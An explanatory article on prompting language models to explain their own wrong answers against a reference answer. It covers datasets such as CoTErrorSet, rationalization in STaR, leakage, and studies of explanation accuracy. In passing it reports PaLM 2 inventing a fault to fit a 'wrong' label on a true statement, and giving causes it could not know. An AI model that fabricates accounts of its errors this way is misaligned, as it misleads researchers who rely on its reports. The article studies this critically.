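# Having a Language Model Explain Its Own Wrong Answers Against a Reference

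## What is being asked of the model?

After a language model answers a question incorrectly, a researcher gives the same model a new prompt containing its wrong answer and a correct one, and asks what went wrong. The model's response is an error explanation. Researchers use these explanations to sort a model's mistakes into types, to warn a model about past mistakes before it answers new questions, and to train models.

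An error explanation can contain two kinds of claim, often in the same sentence. A fault description identifies which step of the answer is wrong and what would be correct there. Anyone who has the question, the model's answer and the reference answer can check it. A causal claim is about what led the model to make the mistake, which can't be established by comparing the two answers.

### Models, answers and training

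A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software samples a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers. A rollout is one complete answer sampled this way, including any written reasoning.

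Models often do much better when they write out intermediate steps before the result, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, found that it raised the score of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, from 17% to 56% on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. Writing out the steps also means that a model explaining its wrong answer can identify the step that went wrong, which it couldn't do if it had given only a number.

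The reference is the answer or worked solution that the researcher treats as correct. Many questions already have one. For example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems, each with a human-written solution of two to eight steps in ordinary language.

Research in this field often uses two kinds of training. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on chosen examples, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each of the model's own rollouts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely.

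Training text is on-policy if the model being trained would itself be likely to produce it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training on off-policy text to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The novice sees excellent moves, but in positions that novices rarely reach. References tend to be off-policy in the same way. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how probable various training texts were under a 4-billion-parameter model. The reference solutions, written by people or a Google model, were the least probable, and corrections that the small model had written itself were the most probable. Part of the appeal of having a model explain its own errors is that the text it writes is likely to be closer to on-policy.

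### The task and its neighbours

One example from Tong and colleagues, short enough to keep in mind throughout, is a problem from the GSM8K training set that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) also prints as a sample. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? The reference halves 48 to get 24 for May, then adds 48 and 24 to get 72. PaLM 2 instead doubled 48 to get 96 for May, which gave a total of 144.

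Write *x* for the question, *w* for the model's wrong answer, *r* for the reference and *e* for the explanation. Let π(· | *c*) stand for the probabilities that the model gives to texts following a prompt *c*. The task then has two lines:

$$w \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \quad \text{where the final answer of } w \text{ differs from that of } r$$

$$e \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, w, r)$$

The same π appears in both lines, which makes *e* the model's own account. The prompt in the second line includes the text of *w* but no record of the internal computation that produced it. In practice, this prompt also includes an instruction, such as a request to name the wrong step. Because the same weights process the text of *w* again, the model may have some advantage over an outsider in explaining it, but this has to be tested by experiment.

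Many versions of the task ask for the first error, which in Natalia's case is the May step. The addition after it, 48 + 96 = 144, is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so it could be judged right or wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, and it becomes unclear what it would mean for each of them to be correct. Asking for the first error avoids this problem.

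Without *r*, the second line becomes *e* ~ π(· | *x*, *w*), and the task becomes self-critique. This is harder because the model now has to judge whether *w* is wrong, which it doesn't need to do when the prompt includes a reference. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers with no outside feedback. Results depended heavily on the task. On logic puzzles where a model can mechanically test a proposed solution, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and almost never made a right answer wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

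Another variation keeps the wrong answer but has a different model explain it. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the question and a wrong solution, usually from a weaker model. GPT-4 had to identify the incorrect step, explain what was wrong with it and solve the problem from there. They used the reference only to filter the corrections, keeping those whose final answer matched it, and did not include it in the prompt. Any success therefore depends on GPT-4's ability to solve the problem, which the weaker model may lack.

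Yang and colleagues roughly measured these differences on 334 competition maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. A model located the first error in a failed attempt and wrote one replacement step, and the small model continued from that step 32 separate times.

| Who wrote the replacement step | Reference in the prompt? | Problems solved at least once | Share of continuations that were right |
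|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the original wrong step stayed) | – | 29 of 334 | 0.07% |
| The same model | No | 47 of 334 | 0.17% |
| The same model | Yes | 80 of 334 | 1.56% |
| A larger model (30 billion parameters) | Yes | 101 of 334 | 2.87% |

Adding the reference helped more than moving to the larger model did. But starting afresh from the question solved 40 problems, so the small model's corrections without a reference helped very little. The models wrote replacement steps, and a model could write a good one without being able to explain the error. Some of the gain may also come from leakage, where the new text includes content from the reference that the model could not have worked out itself. Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that contained the final answer, but a step can give away the key idea without stating the answer.

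Some recent methods fall between these cases. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model diagnose its own attempts at multi-step tasks knowing only whether each attempt succeeded, with no worked solution to compare against. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has a separate model make a comparison, but the "reference" is an attempt that agrees with the most common answer among several. If most of the attempts share a mistake, the explanation will describe errors in an answer that was right.

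### Three explanations of the same mistake

Suppose that the model, shown its 144 beside the reference, produces one of these:

- "The May step is wrong. Half of 48 is 24, not 96, so the total should be 72."
- "I misread 'half as many' as 'twice as many'."
- "I should check the arithmetic more carefully."

The first is a fault description, which a reader can check in a few seconds. The question has "half as many", the answer has 48 × 2, and the reference has 48/2. Checking a longer solution may need an expert or another model, but all the evidence is still in the question, the answer and the reference. Whether the description is true doesn't depend on what happened inside the model.

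The second is a causal claim, and the wrong answer alone can't confirm it because several other causes could have produced the same answer. The model might have processed the phrase correctly and then followed a pattern from other word problems, in which the second month's sales are usually larger. An earlier example in the prompt might have involved doubling. Or the multiplication sign may have been an unlikely token that happened to be sampled, with the rest of the answer following from it, in which case there is hardly any cause to find. To tell these apart, someone has to change the supposed cause, for instance by rewording "half as many", then sample many new answers and see whether the doubling becomes rarer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) relies on experiments of this kind because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown.

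The third is generic advice that fits almost any wrong answer to a maths problem. It would not have helped here, since both of the model's calculations, including 48 × 2 = 96, are correct. The only way to test advice like this is to check whether answers improve when the model receives it, and an improvement still wouldn't show that the advice described this mistake.

One quick way to spot generic advice is to move an explanation to a different problem and see whether it still fits. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models with their own written reflections, reports a similar test. GPT-4 judged 200 pairs of reflections, some matched to their problem and some swapped in from another. The matched ones contained relevant information in 78–91% of cases and the swapped ones in 8–15%. So a reflection can be quite specific to its problem, though it may still be incorrect.

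Real explanations mix the three. Tong and colleagues asked PaLM 2 for the reasons behind its mistakes, and on the Natalia problem it wrote: "Mistaking multiplication for division led to a significant overestimate of the total clips sold." As a description of the fault, this is correct but incomplete. The operation was wrong and the total was too high. As a causal claim, it is doubtful, because PaLM 2 also named the error "Misinterpretation of Given Data". Confusing two operations and misinterpreting the question are different causes, and the text of the answer gives no reason to prefer either.

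Another explanation in the collection turns into advice. PaLM 2 was asked which meridian crosses a list of continents and oceans, and it answered the 180th. Its explanation correctly states that the 180th meridian runs mostly through the Pacific, then discusses the importance of fact-checking in educational content. It misses the odder problem that the reference answer is also wrong. The reference gives the Cimarron meridian, which is a surveying line in the Oklahoma panhandle. A model that takes the reference as given is unlikely to catch this kind of error.

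### Why people want such explanations

Wrong answers are common, especially in training, where developers deliberately pick hard problems. When Yang and colleagues sampled groups of rollouts on olympiad-level maths problems at the start of training, more than 80% of the groups contained no correct answer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gets nothing from such a group. A common method gives each rollout a score *s* of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average:

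$$A_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages everything in that rollout. With eight rollouts and one success, the correct rollout gets 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that in 59–64% of the groups in their preliminary runs on simulated household tasks, every rollout had the same outcome.

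Even when the advantage is not zero, it applies equally to every step of a rollout. In Natalia's case, training would discourage the correct addition as much as the doubling. *CAPO* (2025) compares two wrong answers to the same problem, one that reasons soundly until a small slip at the end and one that uses an irrelevant method from the first line. A right/wrong score penalises both equally. In a long solution, such a score can penalise many correct steps. Yang and colleagues found that more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step. Working out which steps caused the failure is called credit assignment.

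Developers can address the problem with a second model that scores each step, called a process reward model, but building one takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues cite a series of such models that took roughly three million rollouts to train. They argue that comparing two texts is easier than solving a problem, so a model may be able to find its error by comparing its answer with a reference solution that it could not have produced. References for hard maths problems mostly exist already. Most of the roughly 4,500 problems that Yang and colleagues collected came with one, and Google's Gemini wrote references for the rest.

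For this purpose, the fault description is nearly all that matters. A training example that replaces "48 × 2 = 96" with "48/2 = 24" is the same whatever made the model double. The description must be correct, though, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a diagnosis can get either the error or its location wrong, so that training penalises the wrong step. The causal claim matters for other aims, such as predicting which other questions will trigger the same mistake or finding the phrase in a prompt that needs rewording. Other problems containing "half as many" are at risk if that phrase caused the doubling, but not if the model doubled by chance during sampling.

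## How are the explanations produced?

Whatever researchers plan to do with error explanations, they produce them in much the same way. They need questions with references, a model, and a program that can tell whether two final answers match. For each question *x* with reference *r*, the procedure is:

1. Sample one or more answers from the model, showing it only *x*.
2. Extract the final answer from each and compare it with the final answer in *r*.
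3. Discard the answers that match. Each of the others is a *w*.
4. Fill in a template with *x*, *w*, *r* and an instruction, such as "find the first wrong step and explain it".
5. Sample an explanation *e* from the same model.
6. Parse *e* into fields: the wrong step, the reason and the correction. If a field is missing, discard *e* or sample another.
7. Store *x*, *w* and the fields, and keep *r* apart from them.

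For the Natalia problem, the fault description in the record might consist of the wrong step, "48 × 2 = 96", and the correction, "48/2 = 24". Causal claims tend to end up in the reason field, which the model will usually fill in whether or not it has any basis for the reason it gives.

The first three steps determine which errors the model has to explain. *Reflective Recovery* (2026), a method for training models to recover from their own mistakes, samples many answers per problem at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. This produces a wider variety of errors, and presumably also more errors that are accidents of sampling. Yang and colleagues mostly used problems that their model had failed in all 64 or 128 attempts. Chance doesn't explain failing a problem that often, though it could still explain the particular mistake in any one attempt.

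The grader in step 2 normally checks only the final answer. If the model reaches 72 through two errors that cancel out, the answer passes and the model never has to explain the errors. If the reference is wrong, a correct answer fails, and the model has to explain an error that isn't there.

### Showing the reference, then hiding it

When people eventually use a trained model, it has no reference to consult. Most training methods in this area therefore show the model the reference while it writes the explanation, then leave the reference out of the training prompt:

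$$\text{generate: } e \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, w, r) \qquad\qquad \text{train: increase } \log \pi(e \mid x, w)$$

The model first writes an explanation with the reference *r* in its prompt, then learns to write the same explanation without it. If *r* stayed in the training prompt, the model could simply copy from it, which wouldn't help later when there is no reference. Depending on the purpose of the training, the training prompt may also leave out the wrong answer *w*.

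The best-known early version of this method is "rationalization", which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *STaR* to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In their basic loop, the model writes reasoning and an answer for every training question. They fine-tune the original model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeat with the improved model. Without rationalization, the model learns nothing from questions it fails, so it eventually stops improving.

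Rationalization gives the model a second try at the questions it got wrong, with the right answer in the prompt. In one prompt from Zelikman and colleagues, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the word "CORRECT" appears next to the option "grocery cart". The reasoning that follows is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense. If the model's reasoning ends in the right answer, the researchers add it to the training data without the hint, as if the model hadn't needed it. The whole method brought GPT-J to 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

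Checking the final answer is a weak test here, because the model was already given the answer and could reach it by a bad argument as easily as by a good one. More importantly for error explanations, rationalization explains the right answer, not the wrong one. The model's mistake determines which questions get a second try, but the prompt doesn't include the mistake itself. On the Natalia problem, the model would be given 72 and write reasoning that leads to 72, without mentioning doubling. Later methods keep the hidden reference and add *w* to the prompt.

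Hiding the reference also makes leakage possible. Leakage does no harm in Natalia's case, since a model that can double 48 can presumably halve it. In an olympiad problem, though, the reference might depend on a substitution that the model would never have tried. Once *r* is gone, the training example includes that substitution without showing where it came from.

### How Tong and colleagues built CoTErrorSet

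The Natalia example comes from CoTErrorSet, a large collection that Tong and colleagues made by this procedure. They took questions and references from existing datasets covering school maths, science, common sense and other subjects. PaLM 2 wrote a chain of thought for each question, and they collected the incorrect ones. Then they showed PaLM 2 the reference beside its wrong answer and asked for the reasons for the mistake. The question in their pseudocode is "Why you made the mistakes?", but many of the replies only describe a fault without giving its cause.

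The size of the collection is unclear. The abstract of Tong and colleagues' paper gives 558,960 questions, but the introduction gives 609,432, drawn from 1,060 tasks. The version of the abstract in the conference's online archive also gives 609,432.

To sort the mistakes into types, the researchers extracted keywords from each stated cause, then gave a model all the keywords and asked it for more general categories. Their sample output lists "Mathematical", "Numerical", "Arithmetic" and "Calculation" as four separate categories, which shows why they then reviewed the clusters by hand. They ended up with calculation, numeric and logical errors for arithmetic problems, and logical, commonsense, linguistic and context errors for commonsense problems. Calculation errors were the most common type in arithmetic, but this count is based on PaLM 2's explanations of its own errors and is only as accurate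 as those explanations.

Tong and colleagues describe no check on individual explanations, and the ones they print vary a lot. In one problem, a chicken with 5,263 feathers loses 46 of them, and PaLM 2 answered 5,211 instead of 5,217. Its explanation, "you subtracted 52 instead of 46", correctly describes the error but not where the 52 came from. PaLM 2 also writes "you" and "your answer", as if someone else had solved the problem.

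In another problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. PaLM 2 calculated 12/60 = 2 dollars a minute, and so $100 in total. It explained the mistake as "confusing the rate per hour with the rate per minute", but the text of its answer shows that this is wrong. PaLM 2 was right to divide the hourly rate by 60, but the result should have been 0.2, not 2. If it had used the hourly rate for each minute, it would have got 12 × 50 = $600. A person reviewing clusters of keywords is unlikely to notice that the explanation is wrong.

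Some of the commonsense examples are worse, because the statement labelled wrong is true. For a question about what poison harms, PaLM 2's "incorrect rationale" is that robots do not get hurt by poison. The explanation given is that this is an incorrect generalisation because robots are non-living and "not subject to biological effects", which is a reason to think the statement is correct. The prompt labelled the statement as wrong, and PaLM 2 generated an error to fit the label. It similarly attributed the observation that shoes are not found on all mammals to a "clear lack of understanding of the context".

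Tong and colleagues introduce the dataset with the meridian question, whose reference answer, the Cimarron meridian, is false. The question asks for a meridian that extends across Europe, the Mediterranean, Africa, Asia, the Pacific, North America and the Atlantic. The Cimarron meridian, at 103° west, covers half a degree of latitude, or about 55 km. It dates from 1881, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Cimarron Meridian Initial Point, Oklahoma*, and was meant for surveying a federal no-man's-land between Texas and its neighbours. No answer to the question could be right, because a line of longitude that passes through Africa doesn't reach the Pacific.

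PaLM 2's explanation of its answer, the 180th meridian, is in a field called "Error Causes". It opens with a warning that such mistakes can lead to misinformation, which is a consequence, not a cause. It then attributes the error to "a fundamental misunderstanding of geography". It also includes the objection that the 180th meridian does not cross the regions listed, although the text just before places that meridian mainly in the Pacific, one of those regions.

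The explanation never mentions the Cimarron meridian, so PaLM 2 doesn't seem to have compared the two answers much. If it had applied its objection to the reference too, its own answer would have looked better, because the 180th meridian crosses two of the seven regions, the Pacific and the far east of Asia, while the Cimarron meridian crosses only North America. The explanation also includes no reason for choosing the 180th. A causal claim might have been that the 180th is one of the few meridians that texts often mention, which a researcher could test.

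Wrong references make up a larger share of the explained questions than of the full dataset, because the procedure discards answers that match the reference. If 10 references out of 1,000 are wrong and a model answers 90% of the other 990 questions correctly, the procedure collects 99 real errors and probably all 10 questions with wrong references. About 9% of the explanations then concern an answer that was judged against a wrong reference. If the model answers 99% of the 990 questions correctly, there are only about 10 real errors, and the share rises to about half.

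### What newer prompts ask for

Several prompts from 2025 and 2026 also include a failed attempt alongside a reference. In one of the most elaborate, by Yang and colleagues, the model plays a mathematician teaching an olympiad class, who works through the problem with the reference solution and then helps a student whose attempt has failed. The prompt doesn't mention that the attempt is the model's own. The model checks each numbered step until it finds the first "critical error", a false statement or fallacy that derails the reasoning and that the student doesn't later correct. The last condition excludes slips that the model corrects a few lines later, which are common in long solutions and don't explain the wrong answer.

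The model then writes a replacement step in the student's voice and checks three things: whether the step contains the exact answer, whether it is missing any key insight needed to solve the problem, and whether it comes after the error. If any of these is true, the model has to revise the step. The step therefore can't contain the answer but must contain the key insights, which on a hard problem are often what the model couldn't have found for itself. Including those insights is a subtler form of leakage that the prompt more or less requires.

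Other prompts are much shorter. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), a method for building a playbook of written advice, has the model fill in five fields, including separate ones for the error and its root cause. *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also asks for separate fields and uses the results to improve a model's instructions. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) studies several copies of a model working together as agents. Its prompt has the underlying model review the whole conversation and name the one agent that made the most critical mistake.

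| Source | Reference in the prompt | Request about the fault | Request about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Context Engineering* | Correct answer | "What specifically went wrong in the reasoning?" | "Why did this error occur? What concept was misunderstood?" |
| Yang and colleagues | Full worked solution | Quote the first critical error and explain it | None |
| Hou and colleagues | Correct option | "exact reasoning step that failed" | "detailed explanation of why wrong answer was chosen" |
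| *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* | Correct answer | The step where the mistake first occurred | "a brief reason explaining the issue" |

Only Yang and colleagues do not ask the model why it made the error. The prompt in *Agentic Context Engineering* assumes the most about the cause, namely that the model misunderstood a concept. A model that doubled 48 because of an unlucky token would still have to name a misunderstood concept. *ReflectEvo* (2025), which trains small models to reflect on their errors, asks for "a possible reason for failure" in a few sentences of free text. This wording is more careful, since a model can offer little more than a possible reason from reading an old answer.

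The explanation also depends on whether the reference is a final answer or a full solution. With only a final answer, the model has to work out where its reasoning went wrong, so its explanation can only be as good as the solution it can construct. A full solution makes the mistake much easier to find, but it may use a different method. One student might add 48 and 24 while another multiplies 48 by 1.5, and both are correct. A model that just looks for the first difference will report errors that don't exist. The definition of a critical error used by Yang and colleagues avoids this in principle, because it depends on whether a step is true and valid, not on whether it matches the reference.

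Fixed fields make explanations easy to count and sort, but some models don't fill them in reliably. When Yang and colleagues tried a model of the same size tuned for reasoning rather than following instructions, it often started solving the problem halfway through the comparison or left out the tags their program looks for. Free text avoids this but needs a later sorting step like the one for CoTErrorSet.

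Fixed categories can also force a choice that the evidence doesn't support. Hou and colleagues use six types of error, including misreading, calculation error and conceptual misunderstanding, and assign each failure to exactly one. If several apply, they choose the type based on the earliest point where the reasoning went wrong. In Natalia's case the reasoning goes wrong only at the doubling, which could be a misreading or a conceptual misunderstanding, so this rule doesn't settle the type.

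Hou and colleagues then group the failures by type of question and topic, and have a model write advice for each group. Much of the detail is lost at this stage. For one group of seven failed algebra and number theory problems, the model wrote a generic warning to be "cautious of jumping to conclusions". With chain-of-thought prompting, the advice still raised the score on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, from 74.5 to 81.6 when they selected the style of advice separately for each category of question. This gain is evidence that the advice is useful, but we can infer little from it about whether the explanations behind the advice were true.

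*M2Note* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves detail out of its notes on the mistakes of models that take images as well as text. The prompt specifies a description of the error pattern without specific numbers or names, a root cause in at most 50 words, and a strategy for similar problems. The method stores the notes in a notebook instead of training on them, and gives the model the most relevant ones before it answers a new question.

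The notes leave out the details that a reader could compare with the original answer, which makes them reusable but hard to check. One note gives the root cause of an error about a diagram as "Plausibility is prioritized over fidelity to the visual framework". That might be true, but a reader couldn't tell from the note. Li and colleagues instead test whether a set of new notes is useful, by rerunning the batch of questions the notes came from and undoing the update if accuracy falls. With about 50 notes, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score across six benchmarks rose from 74.3% to 76.2%.

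Other recent methods withhold the reference even while the model writes its explanation. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), one comparison method gives the model three tries at each puzzle. After a failed try, the model receives its own reasoning and the verdict "INCORRECT", and writes at most five sentences on which step went wrong, what to verify and what else to try. It may not state or imply the correct answer, because the next try is on the same puzzle and a leaked answer would make the result meaningless.

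*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) also withholds the correct answer, but gives the model a short reason for the failure. The model then writes new training examples that teach the missing procedure, instead of a critique. These methods have much less information to leak, but the model has to find the error without help. The experiment by Yang and colleagues in the previous section suggests that this is a serious disadvantage on hard problems.

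*Beyond Correctness* (2026) doesn't even tell the model that its solution is wrong. It shows the model a solution that a grader has marked as wrong and asks only whether any step may be incorrect, because telling a model that its solution must be wrong can make it change the answer unnecessarily. PaLM 2's explanation about the robots suggests a similar problem with explanations. A prompt that includes the reference can hardly avoid this problem, since the reference gives away the verdict, but it could allow the model to reply that the answer is right or that the reference looks wrong. The prompt by Yang and colleagues partly does this by telling the model to leave the replacement step empty if there is no critical error.

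The last choice is how many explanations to generate for each wrong answer. Most of these methods generate one. Money is unlikely to be the reason, since Hou and colleagues estimate that analysing 200 failed questions with GPT-3.5 costs about 40 cents. *SkillFactory* (2025), which prepares models for reinforcement learning by training them on their own attempts and reflections, samples four reflections on each solution. The model isn't told whether the solution is right. Each reflection ends in a verdict, and the method keeps only those whose verdict agrees with the grader, so a reflection that correctly calls an answer wrong can pass even if its reason is bad.

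## How often is the fault described correctly, and how are bad explanations removed?

The ideal test would show a model its own wrong answers beside the references, then have experts check every explanation. The closest studies each differ from this in some way. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) showed models the references, but the errors came from other models. In *SRPO*, the model explains its own attempts and is told whether each one succeeded, but not the right answer. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had models explain failures collected from various AI agents. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) had models look for errors in long solutions without a reference.

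| Study | Who explained whose errors? | Reference shown? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirkova and colleagues | GPT-4o, other models' errors | Yes | 66% of explanations matched a person's |
| *SRPO* | The model being trained, its own attempts | No, only the outcome | 67% rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, various agents' failures | No, only the outcome | Under 30% right about everything asked |
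| He and colleagues | Many models, three reasoning models' solutions | No | Best score 40.8% at finding the errors |

### Accuracy with the reference in the prompt

Chirkova and colleagues collected 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, including translation, school maths and several kinds of question answering. A person wrote down what was wrong with each one. A model received the question, the reference and the faulty output, and had to identify the most important issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the model's explanation matched the person's.

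GPT-4o's explanations matched in 66.3% of cases. Qwen2.5 scored 68.7% with 32 billion parameters but only 30.7% with 1.5 billion. Newer models would probably do better, but many of the models that researchers train on error explanations are small. The judge also made mistakes; strong judges agreed with a person on 85–90% of 50 test cases. If judges were equally likely to accept a wrong explanation and reject a right one, GPT-4o's true rate would be about 70–73%.

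Results for individual tasks differed widely from the average. GPT-4o matched the person in 94% of cases where a model had to convert pizza orders into a formal notation, and in 15 of 17 cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with one right answer and a few short steps. It matched in 4 of 21 cases on questions from a lifestyle forum. These questions can have many good answers, so a difference from the reference may not be an error.

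Some bad explanations are easy to recognise. In one case, the reference was in Russian but the answer gave a name in English, so a program searching the answer for the reference text found nothing. GPT-4o's explanation was that the answer contained extra information, which can't stop a search from finding a phrase. In another case, the question was ambiguous and both the answer and the reference were reasonable, but GPT-4o's explanation was only that the answer lacked the reference's wording. PaLM 2's explanation for the Cimarron meridian was similarly wrong, because the fault it identified in the answer was also in the reference.

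In a third case, the person and GPT-4o explained different things. The person wrote that the software had cut the answer off at a length limit, and GPT-4o wrote that the answer was incomplete. The judge counted this as a mismatch, although GPT-4o had described the fault correctly and only left out the cause the person claimed. Scores like 66% therefore somewhat understate how often the fault description is right.

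The annotators skipped outputs with several issues, cases where the reference looked wrong, and cases they lacked the expertise to judge. A real collection of errors includes all of these, and they are probably harder to explain.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) also used references to analyze about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models. An analyst model received any available reference, along with correct answers from other models. It listed what a correct solution needed, checked the wrong answer against that list and named the first major error. A model then sorted the errors into 17 categories.

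A judge model tested the categories by choosing between the assigned category and a random alternative. It chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing would score 50% and many of the alternatives must have been obviously wrong. A judge can see that a multiplication slip is not an "Inappropriate Refusal" without checking whether the analyst found the right step. On one benchmark, the overall mix of errors also resembled a mix people had found by hand, but the totals can match even when many individual explanations are wrong.

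### Finding the fault and diagnosing it

An explanation can point to the right step and still be wrong about what is wrong with it. Huang and colleagues measured these abilities separately on 1,821 recorded attempts at six tasks, such as text adventure games, simulated housework and web shopping. They asked three questions about each attempt:

1. Detection: did anything go wrong that is worth fixing?
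2. Localization: at which steps?
3. Diagnosis: given the correct steps, what kind of failure was it, and what was the underlying problem?

Qwen3-32B scored 95% on detection and GPT-4.1 scored 94%, but a model that always answered yes would also score well because the researchers kept only attempts that added a new failure to the collection. For localization, they divided the overlap between the steps a model named and the correct steps by their combined span. The average score was 0.49 for Qwen3-32B and 0.54 for GPT-4.1. Even when told the correct steps, Qwen3-32B chose the right type of failure only 45% of the time, and GPT-4.1 only 56%. Fewer than 30% of attempts passed all three stages.

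The answer key is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the annotations, and Claude also judged the written diagnoses. A human expert settled the two annotators' disagreements about the main failures. Before that, the models often chose different types for the same failure. Their agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 depending on the task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the low scores may therefore come from failures that have more than one reasonable description.

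Huang and colleagues then tested whether a correct explanation helps an agent to avoid repeating a failure. The agent first received a record of an earlier failure. It then took over another attempt just before the point where the same type of failure had occurred. For failures at a single step, the results were:

| What the model got right about the earlier failure | Failure avoided if right | Failure avoided if not |
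|---|---|---|
| Detection | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Detection and localization | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Detection, localization and diagnosis | 48.5% | 37.3% |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance, because the models almost never failed at detection. In the second row, agents surprisingly did slightly worse when the model had found the right steps. Of the 745 cases where it had, the diagnosis was also right in 363. In the other 382, where the location was right but the diagnosis was wrong, the agent avoided the failure only about 21% of the time.

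Huang and colleagues suggest that locating an error without correctly diagnosing it gives the agent nothing useful to do and may mislead it. In Natalia's case, an explanation might identify the May step but call the error an arithmetic slip. The model would then recheck 48 × 2, get 96 again, and keep the wrong answer.

The mix of tasks may also explain part of the gap. Qwen3-32B located failures better on the simulated housework than on most other tasks, but agents doing the housework avoided repeating those failures only 14–28% of the time, whichever learning method they used. These cases would lower the average avoidance rate for correctly located failures even if the diagnosis made no difference.

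### Are helpful reflections accurate?

*SRPO* analyses 500 reflections a model wrote about its own attempts at competition maths problems. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of each from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (directly usable), and gave 67% of them a 4 or 5 and 8% a 1 or 2. An appendix names a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the original judge.

The unsuccessful reflections fell into three groups:

- 42% gave generic advice, such as to check the arithmetic carefully.
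- 35% misidentified the root cause of the failure.
- 23% concerned problems that needed knowledge the model didn't have.

These are shares of the unsuccessful reflections, and the paper doesn't give the number of those. If they were the 33% that scored below 4, about 12% of all the reflections contained a wrong diagnosis. The last group differs from the others because a model can describe a fault correctly and still lack the knowledge to fix it.

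A reflection can also be helpful without accurately describing the fault. One that the paper presents as a good example concerns the area of a triangle. It gives the base as 4 and the height as 3, then applies the formula to get an area of 6. This would be very helpful to a model retrying the problem, but it is a complete solution that doesn't mention any error in the earlier attempt.

Reflections that scored 5 raised the model's success rate on its next try by 34% on average, compared with 5% for those that scored 1 or 2. We would expect this difference if the best reflections described the error correctly, but also if they mostly contained the solution.

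### Long reasoning with abandoned attempts

Recent models often write thousands of words before answering, so there are many more steps that an explanation could wrongly identify as the error. He et al. collected 1,236 long solutions from three reasoning models and had people with postgraduate degrees mark the sections that contained errors. They then scored other models on finding those sections, using F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8% in early 2025, and current models very likely do better.

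DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own solutions than on those of the other reasoning models, which is a more worrying result for self-explanation. A model that produces a flawed argument may also accept that argument when checking it. Alternatively, DeepSeek-R1's errors may have been harder for any model to find. A reference might help in either case by showing the model the result of a different approach.

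But even with a reference, a model can misidentify errors in long reasoning. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to classify a 7-billion-parameter model's errors on physics problems by giving a stronger model the full reasoning and a verified "golden solution". This failed when the reasoning was longer than 10,000 tokens, which was common. The stronger model often blamed a step from an approach the small model had already abandoned.

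The small model explicitly corrected itself about 31 times on average in each failed attempt. Each correction tends to leave a false statement behind, and comparing the attempt with the reference will reveal many of these statements. An explanation based on one of them describes a real fault, but not the one that made the final answer wrong.

Woodward and colleagues next had the stronger model check one line at a time, but it couldn't judge a line without the rest of the derivation, and one logical step often took several lines. The method that they settled on has three stages:

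1. A model divides the golden solution into logical steps.
2. The model deletes repetition, abandoned attempts and filler from the failed reasoning, then divides what remains into 5–15 steps.
3. The model compares the two lists, matching equivalent steps even if they come in a different order, and classifies the errors.

In the second stage, the model can delete text but not rewrite it, because a model that summarises a derivation might silently repair the error. Deletion could still remove the real error before anyone looks for it, if the model cuts a passage that the final answer depended on.

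They also compared the final code separately. In one attempt, the small model correctly derived a coefficient of 1/4 but wrote 1/3 in its code. The analysis often missed slips like this when they were buried in a long list of steps.

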